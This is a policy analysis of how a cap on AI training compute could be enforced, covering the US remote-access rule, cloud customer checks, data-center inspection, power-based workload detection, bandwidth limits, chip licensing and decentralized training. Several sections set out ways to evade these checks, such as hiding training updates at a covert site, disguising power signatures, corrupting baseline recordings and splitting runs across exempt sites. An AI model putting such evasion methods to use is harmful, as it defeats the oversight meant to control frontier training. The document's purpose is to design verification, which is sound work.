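BIS, the bureau that enforces the export controls, put its rule on remote access into force on November 19, 2026. The rule restricts who can rent chips by controlling their sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China.

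The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". BIS now also requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. The same rule formally removed most of the old diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

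"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. This is more than twice the MIRI draft's limit for new models, but only about a quarter of the level at which the other three designs start to require a license or ban the run.

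BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. This makes it harder for one provider to split a customer's computing among its own sites. Separate providers whose data centers aren't linked could presumably still each supply 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, which could use each provider's chips in turn.

A bigger gap for a slowdown is that the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters. An American developer can rent as many chips as it can pay for and train whatever it likes. The rule is still useful preparation, because data center operators now have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing power each group uses. A slowdown law could use the same records and apply a single limit to everyone.

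### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have done similar checks for decades to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim report that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the US Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry.

Customers adapted as well. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime, so prosecutors can charge it even if they can't prove where the money came from. A slowdown law could similarly forbid customers to split a training run to avoid a check.

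Financial crime rules are expensive to comply with. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The government spends far less. FinCEN, the American agency that receives the banks' reports, had a 2024 budget of $229 million and funding for 350 staff. These figures don't show how much laundering the checks prevent, and shell companies have remained a problem for FinCEN. More reports also don't necessarily mean more criminals caught, because a bank that fears a fine has good reason to report harmless customers too.

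Cloud providers should be able to check their customers more cheaply than banks can, at least under a high cap. A bank has to watch millions of accounts, while a provider has few customers who rent thousands of chips. A large training run is also harder to split up than a sum of money, because the pieces have to end up in the same model. Both advantages shrink as caps fall and algorithms improve.

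Banks also get more international help than cloud providers do. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that don't meet them, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information about suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim would like a similar organisation for computing power. Without one, a cloud provider in London has no routine way to learn that a provider in Virginia rejected the same customer.

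### Providers that develop AI themselves

Many cloud providers are in the AI business themselves, whereas a bank that checks a drug dealer's account is usually not in the drug business. When Google trains its own models in its own data centers, there is no outside customer to check. The same is true of Meta, which doesn't run a large public cloud. Microsoft also has close financial ties with OpenAI, as do Amazon and Google with Anthropic.

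*Governing Through the Cloud* finds "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a cloud provider and an AI developer are the same company or close partners, since both gain from faster AI development. This is a serious weakness because the companies involved, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, control most of the world's largest data centers, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

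The paper first proposes applying the same rules to a company's internal use of its chips as to rentals, so that a company can't avoid the rules by having no customers. It also proposes spot checks, whistleblower protections, and licenses that a provider could lose for false reports. In the longer term, governments could use antitrust law to limit the partnerships.

Regulators could also check whether a provider's figures add up. A chip registry shows how many chips the provider has, and the chip-hours the provider reports for customers, internal work and idle time should add up to the total for those chips. But even a small gap leaves room for a violation. If a provider with a million H100s accounted for 97 percent of their time, the missing 3 percent would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Only an outsider who can examine the machines could find out what they did in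 those hours.

Governments face the same problem with each other. As with chip locations, China would be unlikely to trust reports that go only to the US government, which would be just as unlikely to trust reports from Chinese providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that Chinese law requires companies to help with the country's intelligence work, so foreign developers may also refuse to let a Chinese provider monitor their jobs closely.

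Cloud checks are therefore most effective against a company or criminal group that has no chips and must rent a large cluster from an independent provider. Such a violator would have to deceive the provider about its identity, funding and work, and could lose access mid-run. A patient violator that needs only 10²⁴ FLOP has a fair chance of going unnoticed if it divides the work among several providers. The largest developers and states with their own data centers can use their own hardware to violate any of the caps.

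## Inspect data centers and verify what the chips do

A developer with its own hardware has no cloud provider to check it, so the enforcer has to send inspectors to the data center. Counting the chips is ordinary inspection work, but finding out what they compute is much harder because the operator controls the machines and the software and has good reasons to keep both secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), splits verification at a declared site into checking that the chips did the work the operator declared and checking that this work accounts for all of the chips' time. Inspectors need both checks because an operator could accurately report half of the work and use the remaining chip time for a forbidden run, or account for all of the time with false records.

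### Count the chips and seal them

Inspectors would begin with the building's plans. An operator who declares 10,000 H100s, which use 10 megawatts, but has a 30-megawatt grid connection would have to explain the other 20. The plans would also have to show every cable that carries data in or out and any backup generators, which could power chips without the grid operator noticing.

Inspectors then count the chips. A data center with 100,000 H100s, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If it takes five minutes to open one and compare its serial numbers with the registry, ten inspectors need about 13 working days. With seals on the servers and cameras at the doors, they don't have to repeat the whole count every month. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research compares such visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaty and says they could begin almost immediately.

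Repairs are the weak point, because chips in a large data center fail often and technicians have legitimate reasons to break seals. An operator could report a working chip as broken and take it elsewhere, so inspectors would have to log every repair and keep or destroy the discarded chips. They would also need to control the camera recordings, since an operator could otherwise show them old footage.

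### What distinguishes training from inference

Seals and cameras keep the chips in place but don't show what the chips compute. Training and inference consist mostly of the same multiplications. In inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the weights. When many chips train one model, they also have to exchange the proposed changes, called gradients. Inspectors can look for any of these signs of training.

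Reinforcement learning makes the signs less useful because the model's attempts at a task are ordinary inference, and only the updates that follow look like conventional training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on ways to verify inference, describes a developer that generates attempts on the 95 percent of its chips under inspection and computes the updates on the other 5 percent at a hidden site. The forbidden training would continue even though inspectors at the declared data center correctly reported that its chips were running inference.

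Inspectors may also need to check inference itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if a model can do forbidden research, the enforcer has to make sure nobody uses it for that. This requires checking what the model is working on, not just what type of computation the chips are running.

### Measure the power

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They built a program to recognise training from these readings, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time. They then tested it against 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against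 the hardest ones, which were not in the examples used to build it.

With a 3 percent false-positive rate, Rahman and Tajdari's method would wrongly flag about 380 of 12,500 servers doing permitted work. More seriously, the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could send old readings from a permitted job instead. The method therefore needs tamper-proof reporting, which today's chips don't have.

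An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It recognised training mainly by the brief dip in power during the optimizer update, when memory access limits the chip's speed.

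Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The program caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even without earlier examples of that disguise. The fourth trains only a small add-on to the model and scatters the short updates among ordinary inference. The program caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent once the researchers added a rule that checks for the dip.

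Inspectors could also record the sensor's readings during permitted work and investigate any later readings that don't match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI study, suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code while they make the recording, after which they would need only the sensor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on one H200 GPU. Its program detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

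The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a full-scale system would have to combine the signals from many chips before alerting anyone. The operator could also corrupt the recording used to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to that 28-minute recording, the program completely missed one form of hidden training, without any sign of failure.

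A single meter on a building's power supply would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but only 13 percent of runs disguised this way escaped detection for a whole day. In a small experiment, training this way took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

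These results are promising for large runs, though nobody has confirmed them in a real data center. The simulations did not test small runs. The smallest simulated run used 20 percent of the power of all the AI work, whereas a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days needs only 290 H100s, or 0.3 percent of the chips at a site with 100,000. Batteries could also smooth out the rhythm in power use, and some operators may install them anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then have to put their meter between the batteries and the chips.

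Power is also a poor measure of how much computation took place. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of them. An operator can do the declared work as efficiently as possible, let the inspector assume that it took more energy, and use the difference for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on how much the operator can hide this way:

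hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of plausible energy per operation + uncertainty about idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Hidden work also requires spare time on the chips. In measurements on Nvidia's A100, the meter alone left room for hidden work equal to as much as 116 percent of the machine's capacity for the declared type of work, so it ruled out very little. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format.) That maximum fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions, in which inspectors can also repeat the declared work and watch how the chips run. If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, fifty times the MIRI draft's limit for a new model.

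### Limit the traffic between chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into "pods" of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod can run a chatbot because the chatbot exchanges only text with the outside world. Training one model across many pods would be extremely slow because chips in different pods would have to share gradients, which can amount to many gigabytes.

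According to the essay on verifying inference, fast cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, but a rack with about 100 H100-equivalents needs only about 20 kilobytes a second for text, based on Google's traffic. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would therefore leave room for normal use. At that speed, sending one 10-gigabyte update would take about 28 hours, and sending a thousand in a row would take more than three years.

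Inspectors could enforce this limit with existing network equipment and without reading any code, but it would also block legal services that handle images or video. It offers less protection under a low cap on training compute, since a single pod of 128 H100s can complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 227 days at 40 percent utilisation. Training methods that need less communication would weaken it further.

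Reinforcement learning could continue despite the limit. In the essay's scenario, the hidden site sends parts of the updated model, about 3 gigabytes each, to the declared servers. Each part takes about eight hours to arrive, which is slow but probably acceptable. The servers then generate attempts and send the best ones back among their ordinary outputs. The essay suggests three countermeasures and expects any one of them to hold for at least a year:

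- Inspectors make the operator prove that more than 95 percent of the computation or memory serves the declared model. They can fill the spare memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable times. A server that answers quickly must be storing the data, so it has no room for a hidden model.
- They erase the servers' memory every few minutes, before a new model can finish arriving.
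- They repeat a sample of the outputs so accurately that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry anything else. Current prototypes leave about 1 percent.

When the essay first appeared, nobody had demonstrated any of these at the required level. A note added later calls the memory test and the repetition of outputs "probably workable". The estimate of a year assumes AI systems don't speed up the search for a way around the limits.

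### Re-run samples of the declared work

Repeating some of the work is the most direct way to test whether an operator's records are true. The idea goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip's firmware, its built-in basic software, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in memory.
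2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the code, data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. The operator gives the inspector a hash of each record. This is a short code calculated from the data, and any later change to the data would produce a different code.
4. The inspector chooses pieces of work at random and has a trusted computer repeat them.
5. If the results don't match the snapshots, the inspector investigates.

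Inspectors can catch a violation this way by repeating only a tiny part of the work. If a share p of the segments is illicit and the inspector checks n of them, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a violation uses 1 percent of the chips' time, 299 random checks give the inspector a 95 percent chance of catching it. For a smaller share p, the same chance takes about 3 ÷ p checks. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 0.29 percent of the chips' time over 100 days, so the inspector would need about 1,030 checks. If each check repeated one hour's work by an eight-chip server, a trusted cluster of ten such servers could do them all in a little over four days.

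These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The record must cover all of the chips' time, because the inspector can't draw a job that isn't in it. Adding up the declared work helps to expose missing jobs, but not exactly. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that nominally takes 10²⁵ FLOP but really uses 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips repeat some calculations to save memory. An operator could claim such repetition to cover hidden work.
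- The operator must hand over the hashes before learning which segments the inspector will choose, and the choice must be random.
- The check must recognise every illicit segment. If it recognises only half of them, the inspector needs about 600 checks instead of 300. If forbidden work looks exactly like permitted work, no number of checks is enough. A segment of reinforcement learning could pass if it is ordinary inference by a declared model.
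- The repeated work must give the same result as the original. Chips often produce slightly different outputs from the same input, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them.

Sampling also takes time, while 100,000 H100s working together can complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Under a low cap, an inspector who draws a sample every three months would prove such a violation long after the model was finished, so the checks would have to run continuously.

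A related method records the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would hash all traffic through the data center's cables, so that inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash. The gateway would also remove places where an operator could hide a message, such as the exact timing of data packets. It wouldn't stop hidden training, but it would make the finished model hard to send out over the network. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The building would still need guards and cameras, because an employee could carry the model out on a disk.

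### Build limits into the chips

Chips could also enforce limits themselves. With offline licensing, a regulator issues each licence for a set time or amount of computation, and the chip checks the regulator's digital signature without an internet connection. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes.

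*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licence check that manufacturers could add to existing chips with a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chips would need three fairly common security features: they must accept only the manufacturer's firmware, refuse to go back to an older version without the licence check, and have protected memory so that an owner can't reset the chip's records and use a licence twice.

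A licence doesn't identify forbidden work, but it limits how much an operator can do after expelling the inspectors. With a 30-day licence, 100,000 H100s could still perform about 10²⁶ operations before the licence expired. If the cap were low, licences for large sites would therefore have to last hours rather than weeks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that firmware controls are "not intended to achieve perfect security", and a state could put far more effort into breaking them than a smuggler could.

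In one design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed box that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could count operations, save snapshots for later checks, or encrypt the chip's communications so that only approved chips can read them. An international authority could update the processor's rules without replacing the hardware. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the separate processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Building equally strong security into the AI chips would take perhaps three to five years.

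A separate monitoring device is also easier to trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Neither China nor the United States could therefore be sure that a chip made by the other had no hidden function. The device doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both countries could supervise its production at an older plant.

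### Check the work without revealing it

Most of these methods would be easier if inspectors could read the operator's code and data, but few governments would allow a rival to do that. Someone who stole the model weights would have the finished model without paying to train it. Records of how a military uses AI could expose its plans and weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of such information to that of the locations of nuclear weapons.

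Even a power sensor can be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models and, for some models, text that users had entered. Taking fewer readings per second might reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well at about 39,000 readings a second as at 10 million, so inspectors may not need the faster sensor. But the operator would want proof that inspectors hadn't installed one.

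Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties build, inspect and guard together. The operator would send it an encrypted copy of the requested records. Computers there would check that the records match the hashes from the operator's own site, repeat the work and apply the agreed tests. The inspector would learn only whether the operator had complied, and the operator wouldn't see any secret test questions. Cankaya and colleagues add optical splitters at the operator's site, which would let the operator check that only hashes were leaving for the inspectors.

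The neutral data center would be a major target for spies because it would receive both sides' most valuable secrets. Some AI chips already have security features that keep data hidden during processing, but Nvidia doesn't design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. Inspectors could instead live on site and read the code there, with little contact with their home country. This would require less new technology but more trust in people.

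Military data centers are the hardest case. Exempting them would give every government a legal place to hide a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from weapons and other secret equipment, so that inspectors see fewer secrets. They also suggest research on data centers built in shipping containers, which a military could move to a secret location while monitoring continued. Militaries may accept bandwidth limits more easily than re-running, because inspectors can enforce the limits without seeing any code.

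Baker and colleagues would also protect confidentiality by monitoring only operations that use thousands of chips for several months. That threshold suits a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, but inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft would have to enter much smaller businesses.

### How soon the methods could work

The three main studies agree that checks relying on people can start before the technology is ready, but they differ in how they judge the other checks. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: features on the chip, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the last three, which rely on people, could provide some assurance with little preparation. Operators could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers solve a long list of problems.

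Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect separate devices to be ready much sooner than new chip features, with perhaps several months of focused work needed for the devices. The table uses Scher and Thiergart's estimates for individual methods, except for simple licences, where it uses Petrie's.

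| Method | Time needed | Tests or designs from 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Almost none | — | Don't show what chips compute |
| Bandwidth limits | Less than 1 year | — | Reinforcement learning; training with less communication |
| Recordings of permitted work | Less than 2 years | Test on one H200 | Corrupted recordings |
| Re-running samples | 1–5 years | Design for a network gateway | Work missing from the record |
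| Simple offline licences | Up to 1 year on suitable chips | — | Attacks on the firmware |
| FlexHEGs | 2–5 years | — | Attacks on the box; distrust of its maker |

The 2026 tests make power measurement look more useful than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought an operator might disguise training by making it about 20 percent slower. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by more than that and mostly failed. But their tests and Kimpson's each used a single chip, and neither set of tests covered evasion by a government with years to prepare. An enforcer starting now would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and slow connections between chips, and give inspectors access to code where those were not enough.

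### Switch the chips off

If inspectors can't tell what a data center is doing, they can ask the operator to turn it off. This stops lawful computing too, but inspectors no longer have to distinguish training from inference. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach feasible in less than a year. They recommend disconnecting the main and backup power supplies, then confirming the shutdown by checking the site's power draw and possibly using thermal cameras. Operators should keep AI chips in separate buildings from other computers so that a shutdown doesn't also interrupt a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

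A low reading on the building's electricity meter doesn't prove that the chips are off. The 290 H100s needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run draw only 0.29 megawatts, which the operator of a 100-megawatt site might explain as lighting, pumps and security equipment. Inspectors would do better to disconnect the cables to the server racks, seal the connections and put the cameras on a separate power supply. They also have to keep counting the chips, because an operator could move switched-off chips to another site.

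In a partial shutdown, an operator could preserve some of the benefits by running only the pods whose work inspectors can verify and switching off the rest until better verification methods are available. Letting licences expire could switch pods off remotely, but whoever issued the licences could then disable another country's computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement action.

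Switched-off chips remain a risk because a government could expel the inspectors and restore the power. A large site would then pass 10²⁴ FLOP within hours. Broken seals and lost camera signals would therefore have to trigger an alarm immediately, and the other parties would need to be able to respond the same day. Inspectors could give them more time by removing essential parts, such as the network cables, and storing them in another country.

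## Deal with training split across many small sites

Seals, cameras and power meters work only at sites that inspectors visit. The MIRI draft exempts sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents, because a site that small would need years to finish a forbidden training run. This reasoning holds only if each site works alone. If a few dozen sites can train one model together over the internet, they can break the ban while each stays within the limit.

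### Why chips usually sit together

In ordinary training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works through a different part of the data. After every step, the groups average the changes they have calculated, which keeps the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update one another several times a second, so one slow connection holds up all of them.

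Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. Training the model would take roughly 235,000 exchanges, or 5,000 years.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which needs far fewer exchanges:

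1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site m trains alone on its own data for a number of steps, H, and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ.
3. It sends out the difference, θ − θₘ, which sums up what it learned in those steps.
4. The average of all the differences, Δ, updates the shared model. In the simplest version, new θ = θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the change. Then the next round begins.

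In the original experiments, sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance, which cut the traffic between them 500-fold. Compression reduces it further. A site can send only the largest changes, round them to a few bits, and carry over most of what it left out to the next round.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026), also from Google, describes a version in which the sites no longer wait for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the chips spent 80 percent of their time on useful work when split into eight independent groups, compared with 40 percent in a single group. Closing one site would therefore only slow such a run. The paper also reports that chips of different generations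 can share a run without making the model worse, which would help a violator with a mix of smuggled chips.

### The largest models trained this way

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, took more computation to train than any other known model trained over the internet. The computation figures in the table are based on six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of training data.

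| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware at any one time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 82% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | — | — |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | About 17 sites, most with 8 B200s | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 single A100s in five data centers | 82% |

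*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed over its course. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, over connections no faster than those of many offices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1 percent, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) says Covenant-72B might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

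Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers stopped training it after about two days to save money, so the run was a test of the method. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training was about 65 percent as fast as it would have been on the same kind of chips in one place. Other claims to the record are based on methods or plans. The company 0G advertises a framework for training models with 107 billion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger run on the network that produced Covenant-72B.

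Training over the internet is far behind the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is in the same range, and if frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the newest models have used about 10,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Training over the internet has grown faster, by about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, it would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that organisers can gather enough chips for it to catch up this decade.

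A slowdown with a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP has a problem much sooner, because Covenant-72B already used almost half that much. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a team of ten that began training an open model in the conventional way in August 2026, with a plan that works out to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A group like Covenant-72B's would need only about five times the compute that Covenant-72B used to match that.

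### How many exempt sites a forbidden run needs

At 40 percent utilisation, a site with 16 H100s needs about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Eighteen such sites would together need about 100 days if splitting the work lost no efficiency. In practice it loses some, because the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges.

Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at this rate, 10,000 sites need six times as much computation as a single one, and in general

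extra computation needed ≈ (number of sites)^0.195

For a 10²⁴ FLOP run, this doubles the number of sites from 18 to 36. The next table applies it to larger runs, with 16 H100s at each site and $500,000 for each set of chips.

| Training run in 100 days | Sites, no loss | Sites, with loss | H100s, with loss | Cost of chips, with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 | 36 | 580 | $18 million |
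| 10²⁵ FLOP | 180 | 640 | 10,000 | $320 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,800 | 11,000 | 180,000 | $5.6 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 18,000 | 190,000 | 3.1 million | $97 billion |

The first row may underestimate how many sites the violator would need. The amount of data that Covenant-72B's sites processed in each round implies that each B200 performed about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, less than a quarter of its maximum speed. If the H100s also reached only half the assumed utilisation, the violator would need almost 90 sites instead of 36, but one organisation could still manage that many.

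The last two rows are hardly practical. For 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator would have to rent, equip and maintain 11,000 premises without attracting attention, and 10²⁷ would take about 5 percent of the 60 million H100-equivalents that companies are likely to own by the end of 2026. The loss at that scale is also a guess, since Covenant-72B never merged updates from more than 20 sites at once. Cruz expects diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen participants. But a violator who trained for 1,000 days would need only about 640 sites to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a slowdown may last much longer than that.

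Improving an existing model is easier still, because two exempt sites could reach the MIRI draft's limit for such training, 10²³ FLOP, in about 100 days. Reinforcement learning also suits slow connections, since sites send back their attempts as text. More than 800 machines contributed to the reinforcement learning run for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model.

After one year of threefold algorithmic progress, about nine sites could do what 36 do now.

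### Company campuses and home computers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that train across several of their own data centers and communities that train over the internet. The two groups have little in common from an enforcer's point of view.

A company splits a training run mainly because it can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a network of 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. The fiber would be fast enough for the sites to exchange updates after every step, as in ordinary training, and would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. Google has already split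 the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighboring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Each site in Epoch AI's plan has at least 300 megawatts, so none could pass as a small exempt site, and inspectors would probably be there already. The risk comes from rules that count each site separately. *A Narrow Path* caps a computer's speed at about that of 10,000 H100s, but a company could link ten sites that each comply. The American rule on remote access avoids this problem by counting linked data centers together.

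But inspectors can't rely on finding a special cable between the sites. In Google's simulations of eight data centers, the new version of DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions using 2–5 gigabits a second of bandwidth, which existing connections between data centers can supply. Regulators therefore have to add up the computing a company uses to train each model across all its sites, including those in other countries.

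At the other extreme, volunteers can train a model on their home computers. Folding@home, which used donated computing time to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At a tenth of that speed, an AI training run would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks. But home computers have slow connections and too little memory for a large model, so volunteers have to split the model itself across many computers. Pluralis Research has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way, about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B.

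Projects that pay participants can attract more hardware than those that rely on volunteers. Epoch AI values the machines behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, enough for an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Covenant-72B also paid its participants through a blockchain. But such projects have to advertise, so an enforcer can learn about them. A ban would deter most participants and make the payments harder to spend. The 36 office-sized sites are more worrying than a public project because a single owner could equip them quietly.

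### What the remedies would cost ordinary users

A registry of chip purchases would probably achieve the most for the least inconvenience. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because many sites can now work together as one. If the registry includes exempt chips and adds up everything that belongs to the same beneficial owner, 580 chips in 36 offices appear as one large holding. Ordinary buyers would have to show identification and report any later sale, much as car owners do. The registry would still miss false owners, undeclared old chips, and independent owners who agree to cooperate. A rule against joining a training run whose total exceeds the cap would cover the last group, if the enforcer can discover the run.

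Lowering the exemption would place a greater burden on ordinary chip owners. With a limit of 8 H100-equivalents, a 10²⁴ run would take about 86 sites, and with a limit of one it would take about 1,100. But universities, hospitals and small companies often buy AI chips in servers of eight. Even the 16-chip limit would rule out a server with eight B200s, which has about the computing power of 20 H100s, so Covenant-72B's standard sites would not have qualified. Owners of servers that aren't exempt would have to move them to a monitored facility or rent computing power instead. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site.

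Regulators could instead limit the memory at exempt sites. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while running a finished model takes about two. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes, enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters, which is close to the usual size for a 10²⁴ run. Halving the memory would limit training to 40 billion parameters but still let people run a model with about 300 billion. This would inconvenience only users of the largest open models.

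Violators can get around a memory limit. While Covenant-72B's sites trained, they kept their record of unsent changes outside the chips' memory. To prepare an update, they moved that record onto the chips and moved the optimizer's stored values off. Orion-100B divided one copy of the model among 16 chips in different places, so no chip had to hold all of it. This slowed training, but a violator may accept that.

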